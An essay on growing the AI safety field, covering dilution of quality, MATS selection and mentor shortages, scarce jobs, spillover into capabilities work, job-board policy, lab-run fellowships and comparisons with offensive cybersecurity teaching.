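Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he doesn't really understand the worry that growth will dilute the field's quality. He argues that if outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and later programmes such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, and forums can hide poor posts. As a last resort, funders can slow the field's growth by giving out less money. He adds that most clever people don't yet work on AI safety, so growth may not lower average quality. Even if it does, he expects the larger field to achieve more.

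Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a field of 100 researchers, who each produce 10 units of useful work a year, adds 100 newcomers who each produce 4. Average output per researcher falls from 10 units to 7, but total output rises from 1,000 to 1,400.

This assumes that newcomers take up none of the experienced researchers' time. In practice, somebody has to supervise the newcomers, check their code and read their drafts. The table shows what happens if each newcomer takes up part of one experienced researcher's year.

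| Time each newcomer takes | Work by experienced researchers | Work by newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 40% | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 900 |

Suppose a newcomer produces 4 units of research a year and a supervisor working alone produces 10. Adding the newcomer raises total output only if supervision takes less than 40% of the supervisor's time. If only the field's best researchers can supervise, and each of them produces 50 units, the limit drops to 8%, or about four weeks a year. More supervision can still be worthwhile if the newcomer improves, so the limit also depends on how many productive years they have ahead.

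Weak work can also make good work harder to find. Suppose reviewers have time to read 100 papers a year. If the field writes 100 and half are good, reviewers find all 50 good ones. If growth adds 200 papers, of which 20 are good, the field produces 70 good papers, but reviewers who pick at random find only about 23. They could instead read only authors they already know, but they would then find the original 50 and miss the 20 new ones, so the field would gain nothing from its growth.

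Oliver Habryka, replying to Kidd, doubted that filters stay reliable under pressure. He argued that people who are drawn to a field and then rejected may feel they deserve a place. They learn to imitate what selectors look for, and some push for lower standards. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its admission standards with every programme for four years and had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though he acknowledged that such pressure might come.

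Another commenter pointed out that filtering takes money and skilled people's time, and that good candidates are easier to miss in a larger pool. The commenter also thought that promising beginners need strong peers. If Hanna's reading group fills up with people who haven't done the reading, she learns less from it, long before MATS could filter anyone out. The commenter's broader worry was "Eternal September", an internet term for a forum that takes in newcomers faster than it can teach them its customs. A field that grows slowly has time to teach newcomers what it knows before they have to teach others.

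### Are the newer fellows weaker?

Admission has become harder. Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every application stage). Many fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many also take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they would rather leave places empty than lower their standards.

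Acceptance rates are poor evidence of quality, however. If applications rise tenfold because a fellowship looks good on a CV, the rate falls even if no more strong candidates apply. Habryka noted that his theory, in which more and more people try to game the selection, also predicts a falling acceptance rate. Selection is also noisy: *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessments only moderately predict job performance, and reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

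Habryka and Kidd disagreed sharply about the quality of MATS participants. Habryka thought it was obvious that the median participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and said that half of the participants could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, had all risen consistently, but he had no charts ready to show it.

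Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The fourth had more people who impressed this participant, but also more who were very incompetent. In the eighth, most fellows were very concerned about the danger from AI, but a few seemed never to have thought much about it. Another commenter attributed the change to early cohorts having used up a backlog of people who had cared about AI safety for years.

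Habryka and Kidd partly disagree about what counts as quality. Habryka cares a lot about strategic judgement and little about extra machine-learning skill. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now want good engineers and MATS had learned to find them. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he saw it as an advantage. He also thought the share of fellows strongly inclined to start new lines of research had fallen, while their number had generally grown with the programme. If so, Habryka could be right about the average fellow and Kidd about the total number of such researchers.

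Neither cited a direct measure of research quality. Reviewers could provide one by scoring a random sample of projects from each cohort with the names and dates removed, but they would first have to agree on whether to reward a well-run experiment or an important question. Kidd suggested comparing training programmes' results over several years. He would bet that the average participant in SPAR, a part-time remote programme that had recently accepted about 300 people, achieves much less in research than the average MATS fellow. If he is right, SPAR would be an example of a larger intake with a lower average, although he warned that the two programmes differ in many other ways.

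### Do fellows think for themselves?

In 2023 Kidd described how MATS tried to keep fellows from deferring to their mentors. A month into the in-person programme, each fellow had to submit a research plan that named the threat they were working on, explained how the project would help and set deadlines. Staff told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without taking the mentor's conclusions on trust. Seminars included speakers with opposing views, and staff tried to house fellows with people who had different mentors. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

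Requiring a written justification for a plan should reveal when a fellow has no idea why the project matters, but not when the fellow has memorised the mentor's reasons. A fellow who will soon need a reference from the mentor also has little incentive to criticise those reasons.

Some later comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* suggest that the problem persists. Kidd said that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fellows were generally less interested in them than in seminars. One mentor thought that most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, saying that fellows' careers benefit most from something they can show to an employer, even if their mentor wants them to spend their time thinking. For the latest round, this mentor had picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without producing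 anything.

The choice of mentors may matter more than any rule for fellows. A critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that the accusation concerned two people, that a committee of experts had advised on the decision, and that MATS deliberately chooses some mentors for variety. If most mentors shared one outlook, the field would end up with many versions of the same approach, even if every fellow could defend a plan well.

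### Too few mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. His main finding was that technical organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Even organisations with money therefore hire cautiously, and they trust a reference from a respected colleague more than interviews or publications. A few large organisations had room for more people but couldn't get the posts approved because of their own bureaucracy.

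Teichman's report summarises impressions rather than counting answers, and it covers governance in less depth than technical work. It concludes that fellowships play "a crucial role" in hiring, but it comes from an organisation that runs them. The main finding is more credible than that conclusion because it is awkward for a programme that mostly trains juniors.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. At that ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentor places. If every mentor took part twice a year, programmes would need 800 to 1,000 mentors, nearly as many people as worked in the whole field in 2025. Other programmes must therefore give each mentor more fellows, use less experienced mentors or ask the same people repeatedly.

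The interviews led to six recommendations:

- Assess candidates for longer and in realistic conditions, since a three-month project often doesn't show who can work without close supervision.
- Run four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let employers screen four to five times as many people.
- Give each fellow a standard evaluation from their mentor that covers research judgement, speed, communication and independence.
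- Let technical fellows practise on large shared codebases like those they would meet at an AI company.
- Place governance fellows inside real policy work, for example in a congressional office or a think tank.
- Teach researchers more about strategy, including forecasting, the economics of computing power and which threats are plausible.

Longer assessments, work trials and standard evaluations would help employers choose among the juniors they have room for. The other changes would make juniors easier to supervise. None of these changes would quickly produce more supervisors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests research managers as one way to get more supervision, since a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, but it reports that they are particularly hard to find.

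### Too few jobs

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analysed AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Research was one of the main skills for 1,571 of them, or about 520 a year. The research fellows of 2026 would outnumber a year's research postings by four or five to one. The real ratio is probably lower, because organisations fill many posts without advertising, one posting can lead to several hires, and some fellows go back to a PhD. But fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship.

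Few of the advertised jobs suit a complete beginner. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) also found relatively few entry-level jobs. It classed most AI jobs on its board as junior or mid-career, but its junior category covers one to four years of experience, so a job that requires three years would count as junior there and not as early-career in the snapshot.

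Some posts stay unfilled even though the field attracts many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, yet interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months. The article raises the question of who will end up with the expertise that the field says it needs but can't absorb.

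Past alumni mostly stayed in safety, but many of them graduated when programmes were much smaller. Suppose 2,250 people graduate in a year, 80% find safety work and a third of the others go into capabilities. That makes 1,800 safety workers and 150 capabilities workers, a ratio of 12:1. If safety jobs don't grow as fast as the programmes and only 60% find safety work, there would be 1,350 safety workers and 300 capabilities workers, a ratio of 4.5:1. At Kidd's exchange rate, this second group would still do far more good than harm.

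The next programme could do harm even if the average one does good. If the number of safety posts is fixed, 100 more graduates leave 100 more people without one. If a third of those people take capabilities jobs, and each such hire increases the labs' total staff by 0.2, the labs gain about seven workers. Safety gains none, so the programme cannot be a net benefit, however many capabilities workers one safety worker is assumed to offset.

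In practice a larger pool lets employers choose better people, and some graduates create posts of their own. In 2023 Kidd responded to the job shortage partly by pointing out that three MATS alumni had already started teams or organisations that could hire others. At MATS's later rate, about ten of those 100 graduates would co-found an organisation. If that created 20 safety posts, the balance would look good again, provided the new organisations brought new money into the field and found supervisors outside existing teams.

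Nobody has shown how many people turn to capabilities because they can't find safety work. Kidd estimated in late 2025 that about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs, but the estimate doesn't cover whether they had looked for safety jobs first. Rejected applicants are a much larger group. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) says that each fellowship turns away hundreds and sometimes thousands of people, and raises the concern that some will give up on AI safety altogether.

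Other people without a job do another fellowship. In Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship, and 12% had already done one. Clay thought the repeats were inefficient, since none of the nine programmes was meant to be much more senior than many of the others. A commenter saw nothing wrong with repeating, saying that some people take three months to change careers and others take six.

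The differences between programmes fit the commenter's view fairly well. ERA's fellows often went on to another programme, whereas MATS fellows were more likely to have done one beforehand, so people seem to use some fellowships as steps towards others. But MATS alumni may go on to another fellowship less often because employers want them more, and Clay's data can't separate the two explanations. In either case, repeat fellows take up mentors' time. If 12% of places in 2026 went to people who had already done a fellowship, they would fill 240 to 300 places.

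### If AI learns faster than the newcomers

In 2026 a participant in an online discussion of field-building guessed that half the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI at research, because AI will improve faster than they do. The participant expected AI to outperform the best human experts by 2028, and would already give less priority to the early stages of the pipeline.

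The argument is about people like Hanna, who began as a second-year student. If she needs three years to become a useful researcher and AI can do the same work after two, her mentors will have trained her for research that AI can already do. If she needs only one year, they get a year of useful work from her before AI can do it.

The people MATS interviewed in 2025 partly agreed. They said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code that somebody later has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Two years after the interviews is late 2027, less than a year after the January 2027 MATS cohort starts.

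Yet employers still mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over the daily experiments. A programme that trains people for today's vacancies may therefore be preparing them for work that the same employers expect AI to take over. These forecasts could be wrong, and Teichman said MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had been.

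One reply to the original argument was that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and more by helping others understand the situation, working out how to reduce the risk, and building tools that help governments or companies coordinate. The person who made the argument agreed that it applies much less to policy and communication, but added that people who can't contribute to research find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators. Others answered that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that many people, including some university students, had done useful work within a year of getting involved. If that is typical, the argument counts mainly against recruiting in secondary schools.

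Job adverts also suggest that the field needs more than researchers. In Żurek's data, 52% of 349 leadership posts called for management skills and fewer than 9% for research skills. But policy and management take time to learn too. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for governance work don't know how government institutions operate, and that they can learn much of this only by working with those institutions.

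People who already have such experience would need less training, and AI is less likely to overtake them before they become useful. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as government, law and technology. Several people involved in hiring described testing candidates' values with questions that reward familiarity with the AI safety community. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Eight months is a large part of the time left if AI surpasses the best experts in 2028.

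## How programmes select, teach and place people

Training programmes can try to limit capabilities spillover when they select people, decide what to teach them and help them find jobs. Like employers who test applicants' values, they need to know whether someone will still care about safety once the work is dull and a rival employer offers more money, but they have to judge this years earlier and with less evidence.

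### How MATS tried to put off the wrong applicants

In 2023 Kidd described how MATS tried to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and discourage those who mainly wanted a start in AI. It advertised by word of mouth and in places where people already discussed AI safety, such as specialist chat groups, LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours job board. MATS paid much less than its typical fellow could earn in an industry internship, but more than a comparable academic salary. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety and know roughly as much as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Kidd contrasted this with MLAB, an engineering bootcamp that had no such requirement.

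These measures address the risk that participants will go on to cause harm. MATS cited 381 responses to an interest form as evidence that the measures worked. Most respondents had heard of the programme through the AI safety and effective altruism communities, but this doesn't show what applicants did afterwards. Advertising to insiders also has a drawback, because people who have read the same forums tend to share the same assumptions.

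MATS began to relax this restriction almost at once. Kidd reported that it advertised its summer 2023 programme on Twitter, and that Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, mentioned it on his YouTube and TikTok channels. MATS expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but had not yet seen many people arrive that way. By 2026 it was openly looking for people the usual routes miss, including researchers new to machine learning and policy professionals with a background in national security, and told them that applying would take only an hour or two.

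Low pay is a weaker filter against people motivated by money than it looks. Suppose Hanna gives up $30,000 by choosing a three-month fellowship over an internship that pays $10,000 a month more. If the fellowship raises her chance of a $500,000-a-year job at a lab by ten percentage points, it adds $50,000 to her expected pay in the first year alone, so she should apply even if she cares only about money. Low pay does keep out people who can't live on less for three months, such as a parent with a mortgage, whatever they think about AI. MATS will raise its stipend from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 for the cohort that starts in January.

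### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

Until 2026, each MATS mentor or research group reviewed its own applicants, with some central scoring in the later cohorts. For the summer 2026 programme MATS reviewed everyone centrally, in the three stages that MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes:

1. About 2,200 people described their background, experience and motivation, and chose the kinds of research that interested them. An AI model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
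2. An AI model scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and roughly the top 600 advanced.
3. Applicants chose particular mentors, who ranked the people who had applied to them. MATS then made about 120 offers.

For people who wanted to run experiments on AI models, the largest group, the score was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

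Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS multiplied an applicant's mark for research skills by 0.85 if their experience was in a field neighbouring the mentors' and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

The formula does not include motivation. Suppose Hanna gets 70 out of 100 for research, 60 for machine learning, 50 for software, 90 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. Her technical mark is 63 and her total is about 68. Omar, an invented engineer who wants a pretraining job and has no interest in safety, gets 80, 90, 80, 70 and 60 in the same order. His technical mark is 83. Even if MATS cuts his research mark to 68 because he comes from a neighbouring field, his total of about 72 is still higher than hers.

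In MATS's eighth and ninth programmes, central reviewers scored applicants on "AI safety motivation", according to *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* In 2026 mentors could still favour applicants who seemed motivated, but the formula had already determined most of the list they chose from. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well anyone can judge motivation from an application.

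### Can an application show why someone applied?

In 2026, MATS asked applicants for three signs of engagement with AI safety. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks, ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, and wrote how long they had been involved. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. It then checked whether the three signs predicted that at least one mentor would rank the applicant.

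The risk-ranking question did best. The numbers of people in the last column follow from MATS's percentages.

| Applicants by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share whom a mentor ranked | Number whom a mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

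Despite the fourfold difference, the question is a poor guide to any one applicant. If you pick one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of activities does barely better than chance, at 53%. MATS suggests this is because the count doesn't show whether someone's involvement was serious or superficial. The figure for length of involvement is 60% among the 1,235 people who gave a usable answer.

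MATS attributes most of the risk-ranking question's effect to the earlier stages, because low scorers seldom reached the mentors. That is puzzling if the formula ignored motivation. Either the first screen considered the answer, or people who gave unusual rankings also had weaker research records, in which case the question partly measures ability. Among the 791 experimental applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was still 61%, so more of the effect remained at that stage than MATS's summary implies.

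A programme could use the question as a hard filter. If MATS had rejected the lowest-scoring fifth, it would have lost 17 of the 188 people whom mentors wanted. However, applicants score better when they agree with the reference answer, so someone who has thought for years about AI risk and concluded that the field has its priorities wrong could score as badly as someone who guessed. A strict cut-off might keep out a few future capabilities researchers, but it might also make the field more conformist, which is one of the complaints about dilution.

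The larger problem is that MATS tested the answers against mentors' preferences. Mentors may prefer applicants who know the field, but their preferences are weak evidence of who will still be working on safety in five years. MATS now has scores for about 2,200 people, so it could follow their careers to check whether the scores predict who stays in safety work.

Stated motives are also easy to fake. Anyone can read the field's best-known essays, or ask a chatbot which risks safety researchers worry about most. MATS tells prospective applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", which is honest advice, but an opportunist can also use it to decide what to write. Suppose 220 of 2,200 applicants are opportunists who care little about safety, and 90% of the sincere applicants pass a motivation test. If the opportunists answer honestly and 30% of them pass, they make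 up 3.6% of those who pass. If they learn the right answers and 80% pass, their share is 9%, only slightly below their 10% share of all applicants.

AI writing tools make this worse. In its overview of 31 analyses of fellow selection, MATS (2026) reports that applications did worse when a detector found more AI-written text in them, even though MATS had no clear policy on AI writing. It recommends adopting one, and keeping the risk-ranking question without blindly trusting it.

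A reference is harder to fake because the referee's reputation is at stake. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did, but only modestly predicted how mentors later rated fellows. Relying on them would favour people who already know somebody in the field, and would again disadvantage parents with mortgages and civil servants.

Mentors can't easily separate motive from talent, even after working with a fellow for weeks. They rate fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments probably gives a high mark for commitment too. Applications predict even this impression poorly, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of its variation in the three cohorts that MATS analysed,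 which had 55 to 67 fellows each.

One result suggests that MATS could reduce spillover without much loss by giving less weight to coding skill when it selects fellows. In three cohorts, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how highly mentors rated them. Kidd had cited rising CodeSignal scores as a sign that fellows were getting better, but mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Nearly everyone it admitted had scored well, and a narrow range of scores can hide a real relationship, so the test may be more useful than this result suggests. But if the finding holds, MATS has been selecting for a skill that labs value highly and that made no visible difference to its fellows' work.

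### Teaching engineering or teaching judgement

Programmes select which applicants get a place. Their teaching could then change what participants want to do, or only make them better at what they already wanted to do.

ARENA teaches the engineering that technical research requires, while BlueDot's introductory course teaches the arguments about risk. MATS fellows learn mostly by doing a project, and a month into the programme they write a research plan that has to connect the project to a particular threat. In 2023, fellows also discussed material from a more advanced alignment course in groups that mixed people with different mentors.

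Engineering skill makes a person more productive in whichever job she takes, whereas a good understanding of the risks may change which job she takes. To compare them, suppose a programme has 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, and that labs would make up half of any capabilities work they lost. As before, V is the good that one safety worker does and H is the harm that one capabilities worker does. An extra engineering course makes everyone 20% more productive:

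80 × 0.2 × V − 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × H = 16V − H

An extra course on threat models leaves productivity alone but persuades five of the ten capabilities workers to work on safety:

5 × V + 5 × 0.5 × H = 5V + 2.5H

The engineering course does more good unless a capabilities worker does more than three times as much harm as a safety worker does good. At Kidd's lower exchange rate, where H is a fifth of V, the engineering course comes out ahead, 15.8V to 5.5V. These numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that half of the capabilities workers would be persuaded. Still, they show why someone who accepts Kidd's rate would happily teach engineering, and why someone who fears the labs more would want much more discussion of what the engineering is for.

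After the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, Rocket and colleagues planned to support mentors in AI governance, reduce the dominance of interpretability, change the format of the strategy discussions and test more applicants on software engineering. Kidd later admitted that the strategy sessions never became popular. A programme that replaces research time with unpopular classes may lose good applicants to one that doesn't.

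The safeguards Kidd published in 2023 relied on the research plan and did not ban research that mainly advances capabilities. The plan probably stops projects with no connection to safety, but it would not have stopped RLHF. A fellow who proposed RLHF in 2017 could have explained convincingly how it would help with a serious threat, which is that machines will pursue the wrong goal because people can't write down the right one.

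A better plan would also have to cover what a lab could do with the result, and whether a version less useful to labs would answer the same safety question. This would address harm from the research itself, which selection does little to prevent. Mentors would have to spend some time on it, fellows would lose some promising projects, and staff would need the technical knowledge to spot an optimistic answer.

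It is unclear whether any of this teaching changes careers, but programmes could test that more easily than they could test the effect of admission. A fellowship could admit fellows as usual and then randomly assign half of them to an extra week on threat models, so no mentor would lose a preferred candidate. Detecting a small change in the share who enter capabilities work takes hundreds of people, so several programmes would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

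### What 80,000 Hours will advertise

The placement rule that reaches the most people is probably the listing policy of the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours says that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation, and that some roles are listed mainly for the skills and connections they offer. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, says its policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies. Barnes says 80,000 Hours also would not post a job it thought harmful in the hope that a reader would do less damage than the next candidate, or a job in which a reader could do good only by doing it badly. Barnes thought it would be too morally fraught to suggest such jobs to a stranger.

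Critics have pushed the 80,000 Hours job board towards stricter rules. Remmelt Ellen complained that some of the lab jobs it listed looked like lobbying or engineering support. In July 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called for the company to be dropped altogether, citing manipulativeness, recklessness and a failure to prioritise work on existential safety. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. It kept the security jobs because, it argued, even a reckless company's models do less harm if nobody can steal them. After Raemon's post, it rewrote the notices attached to lab vacancies but continued to list the jobs.

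The policy depends on telling safety jobs from capabilities jobs, but the board's staff normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy when they know the organisation and type of role well. That is too little time to learn what a team does. In the 2024 dispute, the board said it would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year. This is a sensible test, but a reader who took a job there on the board's advice could work on the team for that whole year before the board reconsidered it.

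A job can also change after the board has approved it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting, during hiring, that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. It advises people who join a lab to notice if their work drifts, to keep friends and savings outside the company, and to be ready to leave. People whose pay, friends and opinions all come from the lab need this advice most, but for the same reason they are the least likely to follow it.

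The effect of a stricter policy depends on who finds jobs through the board. Barnes guesses that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public advert, against about 20% of junior ones, so the board mostly influences people near the start of their careers. These people have all heard of OpenAI already, so a listing makes the most difference to undecided readers, who may take it as a sign that the job is worth doing. If the board removed lab jobs, the labs' safety teams would lose some of these applicants, but a candidate with an excellent understanding of the risks would probably find the vacancy anyway. 80,000 Hours could estimate both effects by asking readers who joined a lab whether they would have applied without the listing.

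*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that 80,000 Hours would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had advanced faster than expected. The board still posts junior jobs in these areas. An experienced manager looking there for a job fighting malaria will now find mostly work related to AI and other catastrophic risks. This could bring safety organisations the experienced people they lack, but it also shows the labs' adverts to more people who had no plan to work in AI.

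### Fellowships that the labs run

Some labs run their own training programmes. Anthropic started its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time on safety research. The programme now lasts four months and gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing a month. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those from past cohorts then joined the company to work full-time on safety.

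If the 35% applied to 200 people, that would be 70 people. All 70 would count as gains for safety under the lenient labels, but many would count as spillover under the strict ones. The figure also excludes people who joined other parts of the company, and a critic would most like to know how many did.

The programme has broadened as it has grown. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for the January 2027 cohort, lists tracks in AI safety, AI security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and "ML Systems & Performance". Safety researchers need people with skills in the last two, but so do the teams that train Claude, so anyone classifying the tracks strictly would need to see the projects before counting either as safety. A version of the posting from January 2026 described suitable applicants as motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and excited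 to move into full-time safety research, while the university's notice lists strong Python programming and an interest in Anthropic's mission.

Projects that are clearly about safety also have mixed effects. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this a key part of the safeguards it used when releasing a more dangerous generation of models. The method protects the public from misuse but also removes a reason to delay the release, so jailbreaking is a good example of what Dai means by a legible problem. Other fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain software, which gave defenders a useful warning but also showed that such attacks can be profitable.

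These fellowships cost safety funders little because the lab pays for them, but they weaken fellows' independence. A fellow spends four months among people who have chosen to work at the company, and needs their approval to be hired. 80,000 Hours warns that if she stays, governments and outside evaluators may later hesitate to employ her, particularly if she still owns shares in the company. Leaving has not always freed people to speak either, since until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

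Labs have also begun to recruit more senior people, whom safety organisations need as supervisors. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months.

### Founders and generalists

Programmes can also limit spillover by training people who are less useful to capabilities teams. Kairos and Constellation estimate that only about seven fellowships are for people who don't want to do research, and that just 5 to 10 generalists a year get field-building jobs through existing routes. Safety organisations report that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. The think tank IAPS had thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but 80,000 Hours reports that only a few qualified people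 applied at the same time for a job helping to run it.

MATS started a track for founders and field-builders and another in biosecurity in autumn 2026. It now accepts relevant operational experience in place of research potential, though it still requires strong motivation. The first fellows on both tracks finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know where they will work.

Kairos and Constellation ran the Generator Residency from June to August 2026 for 15 to 30 people. Residents spent the first weeks pitching ideas, then carried one out with a budget and a mentor, for instance by organising a conference or building a hiring system for small organisations. The organisers hope most residents who want a job will have one at a worthwhile organisation within a year. If they succeed, the residency will have produced roughly as many hires as existing routes do in a year, or more. According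 to cleverhack, it has already led to two new programmes: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people who want to move into policy.

This approach addresses two problems caused by fast growth. Managers and founders create posts and supervise people, which eases the shortage that pushes some graduates towards the labs. Spending three months learning to run a conference also doesn't teach anyone to speed up pretraining. But labs need managers too, and a good chief of staff could contribute more to a frontier lab's next model than a mediocre engineer. 80,000 Hours counts operations, communications, fundraising and recruitment among the lab jobs whose main effect is usually to help the company succeed and AI advance.

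People may not stay on the new paths either. Kairos's older programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, trains students to run AI safety groups at their universities. Most of its participants have so far gone into research, although their experience suited them to field-building. Research has clearer career steps and more prestige, and some employers would rather teach a researcher to manage than teach a manager machine learning. Beginners also find it hard to get operations jobs, because a mistake in payroll or event planning can hurt a small organisation more than a failed experiment would.

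### Rules that would bind graduates

None of these measures prevents a fellow from joining a pretraining team right after the programme. A programme could ask fellows to pledge not to do capabilities work for some years, refuse to help with lab applications, or demand repayment from those who break the terms. Some government cybersecurity scholarships similarly require a period of public service.

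A pledge takes little effort, but Omar would sign it as readily as Hanna. It might help a sincere person who is wavering, because she would have to break her word to accept a recruiter's offer.

A complete ban on lab jobs would also keep alumni out of the labs' safety teams. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 25 would work on safety at labs and 10 on capabilities, and that everyone obeys the ban. If the 25 find other safety work worth half as much, the field loses 12.5V. If labs replace half of the capabilities work the 10 would have done, the gain is 5H. The ban does good overall only if H is more than 2.5 times V, a ratio many times higher than Kidd's estimate. Ellen, who thinks safety research at labs does harm, would count keeping the 25 out of labs as a second gain. A programme like MATS would also have to explain to mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI why the fellows they teach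 may not work with them.

It would make more sense to restrict only jobs that count as capabilities work under both the strict and the lenient labels, such as most of pretraining. Someone would then have to keep track of what alumni work on. Even then, repayment would be a weak threat. Twelve weeks at $6,400 a month comes to about $18,000, which is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a week.

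Funders have more leverage than programmes, because a fellowship can't easily replace a grant. They could require each programme to publish how many alumni work at frontier labs, on which teams, and whose definitions it used. Reporting this would take staff a few days a year and would supply the missing headcounts behind MATS's 8:1 ratio, though it wouldn't keep anyone out of a lab.

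## Lessons from teaching offensive cybersecurity

Protecting a hospital's computers takes much the same knowledge as breaking into them, and a university that teaches it can't control which a student goes on to do. Cybersecurity teachers have argued about this for roughly two decades. In that time, their field has tried several of the remedies that critics propose for AI safety programmes, including contracts that commit graduates to protective work.

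### Why defenders learn to attack

Defenders try to find the weak points in a system before criminals do. Many organisations pay penetration testers to attack their own systems and report how they got in. Someone who has only installed protective software may not know which gaps an attacker would use.

University courses nevertheless concentrated on defence for a long time. Zouheir Trabelsi of United Arab Emirates University writes in *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (denial-of-service and man-in-the-middle attacks) that offensive methods were gaining wide approval, and that many educators had come to believe teaching them produces better professionals than teaching defence alone. Opponents worry that students will attack people without their consent, that a beginner can take down a network by accident, and that the university could be liable in either case.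 The best reply is that criminals can learn these methods elsewhere, so refusing to teach them mainly keeps future defenders ignorant.

Offensive teaching is popular, but there is only limited evidence that it makes better defenders. Trabelsi found that students performed better overall when the course included offensive exercises, and *Teaching DNS spoofing attack*, a paper on a similar exercise, reports the same. But course results don't show whether graduates protect companies better five years later, and the students may have done better only because they work harder at exercises they enjoy.

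Teachers also differ on where students should practise. Trabelsi's students used an isolated laboratory network. Garcia and Straub (2026) describe an event at North Dakota State University where students probed and hacked the real campus network while professionals supervised. Garcia and Straub knew of no earlier educational event of this kind, and hoped it would motivate students to enter the field. The event also gave students a legal way to do something they might otherwise have tried in secret.

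### What students did after class

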